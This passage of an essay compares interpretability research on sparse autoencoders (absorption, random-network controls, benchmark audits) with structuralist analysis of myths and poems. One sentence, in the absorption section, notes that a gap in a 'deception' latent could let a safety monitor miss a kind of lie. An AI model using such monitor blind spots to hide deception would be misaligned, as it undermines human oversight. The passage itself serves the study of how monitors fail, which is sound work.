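The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents that an ordinary autoencoder of similar size had learned directly from activations. Replacing the parts with the closest of these latents made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The larger dictionary's "Einstein" therefore looks like a combination of units that a smaller dictionary lists separately.

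The Einstein latent is probably not just a combination of these parts, however. Paul Ehrlich was also a famous German scientist whose name begins with E, so the parts describe him equally well. The parts the experiment found accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The researchers also chose the second autoencoder's size and sparsity rule, and different choices might have produced different parts. The experiment is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but it doesn't show that the parts are atomic.

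Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size is likely to give canonical units, and that researchers should try several sizes and choose one that suits the task. They cautioned that they had studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. Their advice resembles Barthes's attitude to lexias, except that a researcher can detect a bad choice because the dictionary will do worse at the task.

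### Why sparsity favours merging

An autoencoder can lower its training loss by combining features. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions u and v, each of length 1, and always occur together, each with a strength of 1. The activation is then u + v, which the autoencoder can rebuild using either two latents or a single latent whose direction lies halfway between u and v.

| | Reconstruction | Sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ |
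|---|---|---|
| Kept apart | 1 × u + 1 × v | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Merged | √2 × (u + v)/√2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the merged one has a lower penalty, for the same reason that a square's diagonal is shorter than two of its sides combined. TopK has no penalty, but it also favors merging, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another.

Merging features that never occur apart does little harm, but merging features that vary independently is a bigger problem. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe any coloured shape with two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. If the colours and shapes have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, the penalty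 again falls from 2 to 1.41, even though the network represents blue and square separately.

The number of latents in a dictionary can therefore determine whether colours and shapes appear as units. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, keeping them apart takes 200 latents, while covering every combination takes 10,000. Training strongly favours keeping them apart in a dictionary with 200 latents, and favours merging them in one with 10,000. New combinations could reveal which a dictionary has done. If no blue triangles appeared in training, a dictionary with separate latents could still describe one, but a merged dictionary would have no latent for it.

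### Mammals except pigs

Merging is harder to notice when one feature implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so a model that represents both concepts might activate both when it reads about a pig. A dictionary with one latent for mammals and another for pigs would use two latents for each pig. Training can reduce the sparsity penalty by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent inactive for pigs. The mammal latent then represents mammals except pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption.

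If the directions are perpendicular and both features have a strength of 1, the penalty for a pig is 2 without absorption and 1.41 with it. Absorption can also be partial. If the pig latent takes over a fraction δ of the mammal direction, the penalty is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The first term is what remains of the mammal latent, and the second is the value of the pig latent. When δ is 0 the total is 2, when δ is ½ it is about 1.62, and when δ is 1 it is about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect for all these values, so only the penalty affects the choice of δ. Chanin and colleagues (2024) proved more generally, in *A is for Absorption*, that as long as the narrower feature sometimes occurs, more absorption lowers the sparsity loss without reducing accuracy.

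*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, calls the resulting latents "gerrymandered", like electoral districts with contorted borders. In its example, a latent for words starting with S is active for 95% of them but not for an arbitrary 5%, because other latents have absorbed them. This is like a linguist listing one unit for /p/ in every word except "pin", and another for the whole word "pin". Someone who inspected only the main latent's strongest examples would see only words starting with S, and could easily conclude that it stood for all of them. A similar gap in a latent for deception could cause a safety monitor to miss one kind of lie.

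### Using several sizes at once

Researchers can group small units into larger ones instead of choosing one size. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) start from the problem that a dictionary scatters related ideas across many latents, and that a single sentence can activate thousands of them. They ran a biology textbook through Google's Gemma model and picked out the latents more characteristic of it than of history and geology textbooks. They then linked latents that occurred together in a sentence, paragraph, subchapter or chapter, and arranged them in a hierarchy of broader and narrower groups.

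Maps of the links placed material from the same chapter close together. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers had selected latents partly by whether they were concentrated in particular chapters.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) grouped about 16,000 latents from Gemma 2 2B by how often they were active in the same stretches of text. With two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered ordinary English. With three, the English group mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. Latents in the same group also tended to point in similar directions, far more than chance would explain. This shows that the groups reflect something in the dictionary, but the researchers chose how many groups there were. Similarly, Propp had good evidence for his functions but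 had not shown that 31 was the only possible number.

### Looking for pairs

Lévi-Strauss's critics also objected to the shape of his units. In *The Naked Man*, the last volume of *Mythologiques*, he held that all mythemes must, generally speaking, lend themselves to binary operations, because such operations are built into language and thought. If the method assumes this, finding binary oppositions in a myth does little to confirm it. Opposites are also easy to find. A weather forecast has high and low pressure, wet and dry areas, and north and south, but few people would conclude that the purpose of a forecast is to reconcile them. Lévi-Strauss later acknowledged that critics had accused him of overusing binary opposition.

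The charge needs some qualification, because Lévi-Strauss, in his review of Propp, allowed for contrasts among three terms as well as two and chose oppositions by comparing versions of a story. For example, he would not have contrasted the eagle with the owl if they had never appeared in the same role. But an analyst who is free to choose the versions and the contrasts can still nearly always find a pair.

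In the same review, Lévi-Strauss wrote that a king and a shepherdess in a tale also belong to a system of two oppositions, male/female and high/low. Researchers have looked for almost the same pattern in language models. If one direction turns male terms into female ones and another turns commoners into royalty, then "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" should form the corners of a parallelogram. Li and colleagues searched for such shapes among the latents of Gemma 2 2B and at first found "mostly noise".

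To find out why, they examined known pairs, such as countries and their capitals, in the activations of an early layer. The line from Austria to Vienna should be roughly parallel to the line from Switzerland to Bern, but it was not. One reason was that a major direction in the activations varied with word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The researchers then used linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method, to remove such distractions, and the parallels became much clearer.

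Li and colleagues conclude that the distractions had hidden a real pattern. That is plausible, since word length has nothing to do with capitals. But the method chooses which directions to keep by how well they separate groups the researchers have already defined. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this can make even a poor grouping look tidy. A better test would be to choose the directions using some of the pairs and then see whether other pairs also line up.

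### Straight lines and curved surfaces

Sparse autoencoders have a restriction that is easier to state than Lévi-Strauss's. Each latent has one fixed direction, so it can represent only a straight line. An autoencoder will describe any data in terms of straight lines, even points on a circle, so the fact that its latents are directions is not evidence that the model's features are directions too.

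Some units apparently don't have the right size or shape. Leask and colleagues recount that Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a cluster of GPT-2 latents forms a cycle when reconstructing activations for the days of the week. A cycle fits because each day is equally close to the next, including Sunday to Monday, and no arrangement along a straight line can show that for the whole week.

As a simplified example, suppose an autoencoder has to represent the seven days as points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can represent every day, but most days need two of them at once, and the sparsity penalty can reach about 1.4. With seven latents, one for each day, the penalty is always 1. Training for sparsity therefore favours seven separate units if the dictionary has room. Each unit is accurate, but a list of them doesn't show that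 the days form a cycle. That information is in the angles between their directions, which are about 51 degrees for neighbouring days.

In 2026 researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied this problem in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* They trained autoencoders on artificial data containing spheres, doughnut shapes, Möbius strips and other surfaces. Depending on how many latents the autoencoder used, it represented a surface in one of three ways:

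- In shattering, every point on the surface has its own latent, like the seven days above.
- In compact capture, a few latents serve as coordinates for the whole surface, like the four directions.
- In dilution, each latent covers a region of the surface, and the regions partly overlap.

Goodfire found dilution in real language models. On a surface that represented temperature, for example, one latent was active at the cold end and another at the hot end. The model appears to represent a continuous range, which the autoencoder has cut into pieces, but someone reading the labels for cold weather and extreme heat might take the two latents for a binary opposition.

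Goodfire's researchers then tried to reassemble the pieces. They recorded which latents an autoencoder used for each activation, grouped latents whose patterns of use depended on one another, and examined the shape of the activations in the space that each group covered. They recovered several curved structures from Llama 3.1 8B this way, without specifying in advance which concepts to look for. They regard the method as a stopgap and are designing new kinds of network to find surfaces directly.

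If they are right, the natural unit is sometimes the whole surface, and individual latents are fragments of it. But researchers looking for surfaces bring expectations to the search, just as those looking for pairs do. Nobody knows in advance which shapes Llama contains, and a smooth curve through a handful of related latents is pleasing to find, so researchers may accept one too readily.

### When the restriction fits

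A method that can find only one kind of structure may still give correct results on material that has that structure. Many contrasts between phonemes really are two-way. The vocal cords can start vibrating earlier or later by any amount, but an English speaker who hears a word between "pin" and "bin" has to take it for one or the other. A linguist who describes voicing as a yes-or-no feature is therefore describing a division that English speakers already make.

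Combinations of features can help distinguish a real two-way contrast from one the analyst has imposed. Where English has two sounds made with the lips, Thai has three: a voiced b, a plain p, and a p followed by a puff of air. An analyst could describe these with two yes-or-no features, voicing and the puff of air, instead of one three-way contrast. Two such features allow four combinations. Thai uses only three, but Hindi also has the fourth, a voiced b with a puff of breath, so the features predicted a sound that is possible. Jakobson's way of splitting vowel height also allows a fourth combination, a vowel that is both compact and diffuse, but no language can have such a vowel.

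Researchers could look for the same signs in a dictionary. If latents for colours and shapes occur in every combination, it is reasonable to treat them as separate features that add together. If seven latents are rarely active together and their directions form a ring, a single circular feature describes them better than seven straight ones.

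## Whether the method finds patterns where there are none

Finding pairs or straight lines with a method designed to detect them is good evidence only if the method would have found none in material that lacks them. Researchers check this with a negative control, in which they run the method on material that should not contain the structure. Structuralists seldom ran controls on their own work, but their critics did. One of the critics' main targets was Jakobson's way of analysing poems, whose most famous product was a study of a French sonnet about cats.

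### A sonnet about cats

In 1962 Jakobson and Lévi-Strauss published a joint analysis of Charles Baudelaire's poem "Les Chats" in the anthropology journal *L'Homme*. In the poem, ardent lovers and stern scholars come to love cats in middle age. The cats seek silence and darkness, and Erebus, the darkness of the Greek underworld, would have used them as funeral horses if they had been willing to serve. In the last lines the cats resemble sphinxes dreaming in the desert, with sparks in their loins and specks of gold in their eyes.

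The sonnet has two stanzas of four lines, called quatrains, and two of three lines, called tercets. Some of its rhymes end in a silent *e*, and French critics call these feminine and the rest masculine.

| | Feminine rhymes | Masculine rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| **First quatrain** | austères, sédentaires | saison, maison |
| **Second quatrain** | ténèbres, funèbres | volupté, fierté |
| **Tercets** | attitudes, solitudes, magiques, mystiques | fin, fin |

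Jakobson and Lévi-Strauss noticed that every feminine rhyme is plural and every masculine rhyme singular. They also noticed that eight lines end in nouns, all grammatically feminine, even those in masculine rhymes. They connected this mixture of feminine nouns and masculine rhymes with an ambiguity in the cats, which Baudelaire calls both powerful and gentle.

Jakobson and Lévi-Strauss also found a symmetry in the poem's meaning, in a passage quoted in Somville (1972), *Le Poème « les Chats » de Baudelaire, essai d’exégèse*. In their reading, both quatrains show the cats from outside, first as the passive creatures that lovers and scholars see, then as the active creatures that the powers of Erebus see. The tercets overcome this opposition by showing the cats from within, actively taking on their passivity. Lévi-Strauss had read the Oedipus myth in much the same way, as a device for coping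 with a contradiction.

The match between type of rhyme and grammatical number is less improbable than it looks. By convention, French poets did not rhyme a plural in *-s* with a singular, so there are seven rhyming pairs to explain rather than fourteen separate endings. If a coin toss had made each pair singular or plural, number would have matched the type of rhyme perfectly, in either direction, once in 64 times. That would be impressive if number were the only property checked, but Jakobson's ideal was an exhaustive description, and an analyst who checked a hundred properties with the same odds should expect one or two perfect matches by luck.

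### What a reader can notice

The best-known reply came from the critic Michael Riffaterre, in *Yale French Studies* in 1966. He complained that Jakobson and Lévi-Strauss had built a "superpoem" inaccessible to the normal reader. He argued that a pattern nobody can perceive has no effect in the poem. To find the patterns that did have an effect, he gathered the reactions of many readers, including translators and critics. He set aside their interpretations and kept only the places in the poem that had caught their attention. His readers played a role like that of English speakers who confirm that "pin" and "bin" are different words.

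Riffaterre also objected to the step from grammar to meaning. Bersani (1972) agreed with him that plural endings need not express plurality. "Ténèbres", for instance, means darkness, and French speakers hardly ever use it in the singular. Similarly, "feminine rhyme" is only a technical term and has no bearing on whether cats are feminine. In Bersani's view, Jakobson had assumed from the start that similar sounds and grammar prompt similar meanings, so he unsurprisingly kept finding examples.

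But readers' reactions did not settle what the poem meant. Somville found that the two analyses disagreed about the lines on Erebus. Jakobson and Lévi-Strauss read them as a dramatic temptation that the cats resist, while Riffaterre read them as a joke, roughly "they love the dark so much that they could be the Devil's black horses, except...". Both sides called themselves structuralists and worked from the relations within the text.

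### Patterns below awareness

Jakobson answered in a 1970 paper, "Subliminal verbal patterning in poetry", that verbal patterns can affect people who don't notice them. The idea is reasonable, because speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and a listener may enjoy music without being able to name its key.

One of his examples was "The Grasshopper", by the Russian poet Velimir Khlebnikov. Years after writing it, Khlebnikov noticed that the letters for k, r, l and u each occur five times in the opening sentence, which he said he had not intended. The count is correct, but the sentence has only about 80 letters and the Russian alphabet has 33, so some letters were bound to occur equally often. To learn whether it is unusual for four letters to occur five times each, someone would have to count the letters in many other Russian sentences.

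Jakobson's reply also made his claims harder to test. With phonemes, speakers had provided a check that didn't depend on the analyst. If a pattern in a poem can affect readers without their noticing it, critics can no longer refute it by pointing out that nobody has noticed it, and evidence of its effect must come from something other than readers' reports. Experiments could provide this evidence, for example by measuring whether people remember a line better when it contains the pattern, but they have been slow to arrive. Fechino, Jacobs and Lüdtke (2020) studied how people read "Les Chats" itself, and described their work as exploratory and a first attempt in French.

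According to Gadet's *Symmetry devices in phonology, grammar, poetics* (1996), Jakobson answered the first of his critics very abruptly. She also quotes his late admission that "binary solutions attract me".

### Weak verse, ordinary prose and three bears

Jakobson claimed that a full and unbiased description of a poem's grammar "surprises the examiner himself" with striking symmetries. If these symmetries are a mark of poetic art, they should be scarcer in writing that has little of it. Werth (1976), in *Roman Jakobson's verbal analysis of poetry*, applied Jakobson's method to weak verse and ordinary prose and found symmetries there too.

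In *Structuralist Poetics* (1975), Jonathan Culler applied Jakobson's method of analyzing poems to a passage of Jakobson's own critical prose and found the same kind of patterning there.

Jakobson liked to compare a poem's odd stanzas with its even ones, its outer stanzas with its inner ones, and its first half with its second. In a four-stanza poem, these are the only three ways to split the stanzas into two pairs, so any property that appears in exactly two stanzas counts as a symmetry. If a property has a 50% chance of appearing in each stanza, it will appear in exactly two of them 6 times out of 16. An analyst who checks 40 such properties should therefore expect to find about 15 symmetries in a text assembled at random.

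Jakobson had a partial defence, because he never held that only poems have patterns. He found the same devices in the American campaign slogan "I like Ike", and as Gadet explains, he separated slogans from poetry by saying that in poetry the poetic function dominates. Patterns in prose are compatible with that theory, but it means that patterns alone can't show that a text is a poem, let alone a good one. The critic needs another way to tell which function dominates. Gadet also notes that Culler believed the method fitted all poems, while the French critic Gérard Genette believed that some poets resisted it. If Genette was right, the method was at least capable of failing.

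The anthropologist Eugene Hammel similarly tested Lévi-Strauss's treatment of myth on "The Three Bears", the nursery tale in which a girl tries the bears' porridge, chairs and beds. Leach (1977), in *Oh come, all ye faithful*, listed Hammel's test among the "debunking exercises" that admirers of the Asdiwal analysis, himself included, needed to face. But the story is a doubtful control because it really does contain an opposition and a middle term. One bowl of porridge is too hot, another is too cold, and a third is just right, so Lévi-Strauss could have welcomed the result. A stricter control would have used events drawn at random from unrelated stories.

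### What a failed control proves

If a method scores as highly on a control as on the real data, its score is not evidence that the patterns it finds are real, but they may still be real. If a test for great poetry gave shopping lists the same high marks as Baudelaire's sonnets, nobody could use the marks to tell the two apart, but the sonnets would still be different from the lists.

Suppose, for example, that before anyone tests a latent, it has a 50% chance of matching a feature of the model, and that 95% of matching latents get a high score.

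| Share of non-matching latents that also get a high score | Chance that a high-scoring latent matches a feature |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 90% | 51% |

In the bottom row, a high score raises the chance of a match by only one percentage point, so it is almost worthless as evidence. But because it doesn't lower the chance, someone with other reasons to believe in the latent could still believe in it.

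The conclusion a control supports also depends on what the control lacks. The symmetries Culler found in Jakobson's prose were real, because prose has grammar and grammar repeats itself. His test therefore undermined the inference from patterns to poetic art, but not the claim that the patterns exist.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An obvious control for a sparse autoencoder is a network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything about language. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model. In the table, embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text as it enters the network.

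| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left the model as it was |
| Step 0 | Used the weights from before training began |
| Fully randomised | Replaced all weights with noise that had the same mean and variance |
| Randomised except embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained weights that convert text into numbers and back |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but fed in fresh random numbers every time a piece of text appeared |

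They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on 100 million pieces of text and sampled 100 latents from each. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each latent from passages where the latent was active. Using only that description, it then judged whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures showed broadly the same pattern. The randomised versions did noticeably worse in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which is unfortunate because people most want to understand large models.

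A random network can still contain something to interpret, because a network with fixed weights processes the same word in the same way every time. If "Tuesday" always produces the same list of numbers, an autoencoder can assign a latent to that list, and Llama can correctly describe the latent as responding to "Tuesday". The noise control removes this consistency by feeding "Tuesday" into the network as different numbers each time.

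Heap and colleagues make the point more exactly with a toy model. Suppose the input x is a sparse combination of directions, so that x = Dz, where D holds the directions and most of the numbers in z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a grid of weights W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is unchanged and therefore just as sparse. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and the researchers found signs that a random network with such steps can make its input look sparser than it was. They did not determine which of these effects explains the scores.

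The latents in the trained and randomised models did differ in how many words each one responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this using the entropy of each latent's activity, which rises as the activity spreads over more words. In the trained models, entropy increased from the early layers to the later ones, as it should if later layers deal with more abstract matters. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not increase with depth. Their latents mostly responded to one or a few words. A latent for one word is easy to describe accurately, so simple latents scored as well as interesting ones.

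Culler's test had a similar result. Symmetries in prose come from the grammar that any text must have, just as many latents in a random network probably come from the words that any text must repeat. Both patterns are real, but they come from language rather than from the poet's art or the network's training. Heap and colleagues do not make this comparison, though they do say that an autoencoder might be accurately describing the little that a random network does. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models.

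The method did better in other comparisons with random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing networks in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse, since most words do not appear in most sentences. *SAEBench* also compared a trained Pythia model with an untrained one, and the trained model's autoencoders did much better on most tests that used known concepts. However, a simple classifier that read the activations directly was right 84% of the time on the untrained model and 94% on the trained one, so a network evidently preserves a great deal of information about a text even without training.

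A better control would test latents that a random network could not reproduce. One candidate is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, which also responded to images of the bridge. Nothing in a random network would connect a picture of the bridge with its name. Averaging over 100 latents obscures cases like this because many of the others respond to a single word.

### Random dictionaries

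In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they trained the directions but kept each one's similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. In a third, they froze the encoder's weights at random values, so chance largely determined which activations each latent responded to.

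They trained both these autoencoders and ordinary ones, each with about 74,000 latents, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The table compares the ordinary autoencoders with the ones whose directions could move a little.

| Test | Ordinary training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
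| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In a statement such as "Paris is in France", the editing test replaces some of the latent values for Paris with those for Tokyo. The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language of Paris.

These results are striking, but the restricted autoencoders had much more room to learn something real than "near random" suggests. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees from its random starting point. If it turns that far towards a feature of the model, it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

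Fixing the directions completely is a fairer test of chance, and it lowered some scores. Reconstruction fell to 0.58, and editing scored 0.57 to 0.62 at the settings where ordinary training scored 0.72 to 0.74. Scores for identifying concepts hardly fell, and in one setting both versions scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will line up with almost any concept by accident, and the test selects the best one. Jakobson's critics made the same complaint about analysts who can choose from an unlimited supply of grammatical categories.

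When the researchers kept the encoder fixed at random values, about 30% of the latents still had interpretability scores above 0.7. Between them, the different versions of the randomised autoencoders produced latents for future events and deadlines, for measurements, and for words about kindness. A list of these examples would look persuasive in a paper.

An experiment with artificial data compared the dictionaries with the features known to be there. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and four designs of autoencoder were given the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features, but the others found only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. When all features were equally common, TopK found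 99.9% and another design found 3 out of 3,200. So autoencoders with similar reconstruction scores can learn very different dictionaries, at least on data this simple. The features also occurred independently, which those in a language model presumably do not.

Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They propose their random versions as a minimum standard. If a new design clearly beat them, that would be better evidence that it had learned something.

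### Testing the tests

Designers of sparse autoencoders usually compare them on *SAEBench*, so a bad test there can send research in the wrong direction. In May 2026, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited six of its tests. It checked whether each test's score stays the same on repeated runs, rises as an autoencoder trains, and tracks the correct answer when that is known.

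Two tests did badly. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on misleading examples, such as a set in which every doctor is a man, and then remove the latents most closely linked to gender. If the dictionary is good, this should remove most of the bias. In targeted probe perturbation, they train one classifier for each of several related categories, such as professions, and remove the latents that matter most to one classifier. With a good dictionary, this should damage that classifier without damaging the others.

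When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, scores on both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell as the autoencoders were trained. In the earlier comparison on *SAEBench*, targeted probe perturbation had given higher scores to autoencoders for the untrained Pythia model, and its developers had warned that the comparison might be misleading. Chanin's finding is a further reason to distrust that result. It also makes the trained model's higher score on spurious correlation removal somewhat weaker evidence.

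To check scores against the truth, Chanin used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each, which he assumed would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. The rest served as a negative control, since an autoencoder should not get credit for features it has not learned. The table shows how closely each test's ranking of the autoencoders matched their ranking by similarity to the true features. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and negative values mean that better autoencoders tended to score lower.

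| Test | Features the dictionary should contain | Negative control |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying combinations of features from 16 latents | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, removing 10 latents | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, removing 500 latents | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Identifying features from a few latents passed the negative control. Targeted probe perturbation failed it, because its scores agreed better with the truth on the features it should have ignored than on the features it should have measured. Spurious correlation removal had no negative control because the rarer features did not occur often enough, but Chanin tested it on a perfect dictionary he had built from the true features. Eleven of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than this dictionary.

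The audit also helps interpret the small gaps that Korznikov and colleagues reported. Chanin repeated each test five times on one autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma to work out how large a difference between two single runs must be before it is probably more than noise. For interpretability the threshold was 0.016, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 may well be a real but small advantage for ordinary training. For identifying a concept from one latent it was 0.035, which is larger than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69. These thresholds are only a rough guide, since the two projects did not use identical autoencoders or procedures.

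Noise matters most when researchers compare similar designs, as they usually do. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. On many measures, including some versions of both failed tests, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. Only seven of the 34 measures clearly separated the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the others was a newer version of the concept test, which uses 113 sets of examples instead of five, but even that did not distinguish the variants well.

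## Who decides what a unit means

Anyone who presents a unit of myth or a latent claims that some items belong together and, by naming the group, claims what they have in common. Either claim can be wrong when the other is right. Nineteenth-century astronomers were right to recognise spiral nebulae as a distinct class, but many mistook these other galaxies for clouds of gas inside our own. A latent for words starting with S has a clear name but a faulty group if it stays inactive for an arbitrary 5% of those words.

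Linguists looking for phonemes only had to group sounds correctly. The sound /p/ has no meaning of its own, so a linguist could call it "number 7" without changing the analysis. Magaña, in *Una lectura de Levi-Strauss*, quotes a 1960 passage in which Lévi-Strauss accepts that units of myth (mythemes), unlike phonemes, contrast elements that already have meanings. De Ruijter, in *The Structuralism of Levi-Strauss*, makes this a criticism, arguing that elements of a culture have a rich content that their position in a system doesn't fully determine. An analyst of myth therefore has to group the elements and also supply a meaning for each group.

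### The Oedipus columns under plainer names

Suppose a reader keeps every grouping in the Oedipus table but relabels the columns. One column is now labelled "people who seek, marry or bury a close relative", and another "killings within a family". The other two are labelled "heroes who defeat monsters" and "men whose names suggest trouble walking".

With these labels, the table contains no contradiction, and nothing in it concerns birth from the earth. Lévi-Strauss concluded that the myth is a way of coping with a conflict between two beliefs about human origins. He could reach that conclusion only because he had labeled the monsters' deaths a denial that humans come from the earth, and the names that suggest limping a sign that they do.

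The family columns depend on their names too. "Overrating" and "underrating" are opposites whatever an analyst files under them, so the binary opposition comes partly from the wording. "Overrating" also implies that the characters value their relatives too much, but burying a brother was a duty in ancient Greece, and searching for an abducted sister is hardly excessive. Readers given only the name "overrating of blood relations" and a shuffled list of episodes might well pick out Oedipus's marriage and leave out the burial and the search. Lévi-Strauss could have tried this test on his colleagues, and researchers now score the names of latents in much the same way.

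### What the Tsimshian sources supported

The Asdiwal analysis gave critics more to check, because Lévi-Strauss tied its oppositions to facts about Tsimshian society. The Tsimshian trace descent through the mother. He thought contrasts in the story, such as land and water, could all be traced to a conflict between a person's ties to the mother's family and to the father's. He argued that marriage between a man and his mother's brother's daughter ought to ease this conflict, and he read the myth as an admission that it doesn't.

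Thomas, Kronenfeld and Kronenfeld attacked this reading in "Asdiwal Crumbles" (1976). *Structuralism and "The Story of Asdiwal"* (McLaren, 1990), a thesis that defends structuralism, sets out much of their case. The critics asked whether Lévi-Strauss's sources contained clear evidence of the conflict. He had claimed that the Tsimshian normally lived with the father's people, but only the anthropologist Franz Boas supported this. Another ethnographer, Viola Garfield, seemed to describe men living with their mother's brother. Lévi-Strauss had also suggested that children moved to this uncle's house at a certain point in their lives, which would have sharply divided the two sides of the family. The critics found no support for this in the ethnography, and the children may have moved freely between the two houses.

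Part of the trouble was that "patrilocal" can mean either that a man lives with his father's people or that a wife lives with her husband's people. If a man lives with his mother's brother and his wife joins him there, the household is patrilocal only in the second sense. Thomas, Kronenfeld and Kronenfeld accused Lévi-Strauss of taking advantage of this ambiguity.

They also denied that the oppositions he had found in one version of the story appeared in the others. But their main charge was that his procedure was arbitrary, because he could just as well have linked the same "basic tension" to different oppositions, or the same oppositions to a different tension. If so, even a correct set of groups would not have determined what the myth was about.

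McLaren adds that the comparison between myth and society was partly circular, because a myth is bound to match a society reconstructed from its myths. Boas based his description of Tsimshian society on its myths, and he spent only about seven and a half weeks in Tsimshian territory, mostly collecting texts. Lévi-Strauss called this use of myths "rash", yet McLaren counts 34 of his 73 or so references to ethnography as citing the book in which Boas did it, and only nine as citing Garfield.

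Even so, McLaren blames Lévi-Strauss rather than his method. Lévi-Strauss had insisted that an analyst must use every version of a myth, but he drew the structure of this one mainly from a version published in 1912. McLaren reanalysed the myth using six versions and found that its basic opposition was between competition and cooperation, not between the mother's line and the father's. Her analysis has a broader base, but it hardly answers the charge of arbitrariness, since the critics had said that the method could lead to a different basic opposition. It would be more convincing if other analysts followed her rules and independently found the same opposition. De Ruijter, who is also sympathetic to structuralism, traces its failings to its core assumptions rather than to careless practice, and wants explicit rules for what counts as proof.

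Dürr (2017), in *La Geste d'Asdiwal*, went back to the Tsimshian text and found that the particles for "up" and "down" occur 18 and 24 times. This gives Lévi-Strauss's contrast between high and low some basis in the storyteller's words. But Dürr gives the contrast a more practical meaning. The hero goes up to hunt, and he or his family bring food down, which makes him prosperous and famous. Any story about hunting in the mountains would probably use these particles often, so the counts alone don't show that the contrast organises the myth.

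Dürr also describes a group of events that Lévi-Strauss left out. The hero receives a new name at each of three feasts, and the storyteller then calls him by that name, first Asdiwal, then Potlatch-Giver, then Stone-Slinger. Tsimshian nobles established their rank through names and titles. An analyst who asked a Tsimshian audience what the story was about might have begun with the feasts.

### Leach's complaint

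Edmund Leach, a British anthropologist who admired the Asdiwal analysis, complained more broadly that Lévi-Strauss always seemed able to "find just what he is looking for". In Leach's view, Lévi-Strauss accepted dubious evidence when it fitted his expectations, and ignored or attacked evidence that didn't. Leach compared him to an advocate defending a cause. The blog post *Claude Lévi-Strauss One Hundredth Birthday* (2008) reprints the passage from Leach's 1970 book on Lévi-Strauss.

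Leach's explanation was that Lévi-Strauss had never stayed in one place in Brazil for more than a few weeks. With good interpreters, an anthropologist can form a neat model of a society within a few days, but one who stays for six months and learns the language will find that very little of the model survives. Leach thought that Lévi-Strauss mistook such early models, which consisted mostly of the observer's presuppositions, for the way people understood their own society.

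Magaña reports a similar objection from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who thought the interpreter was applying the oppositions to the material. He also describes an attempt in 1967 to restate *Mythologiques* in formal logic. The attempt failed mainly because Lévi-Strauss's choice of myths, and of the part each one played, seemed arbitrary.

In 1977 Leach still sided with Lévi-Strauss, "with heavy qualification", but he acknowledged that journals kept publishing articles in which the technique failed when applied "in an even mildly unsympathetic manner". A language model that labels latents isn't defending a theory of kinship, and it can apply the same instructions to thousands of units, so it might seem to avoid this problem.

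### How a latent gets its label

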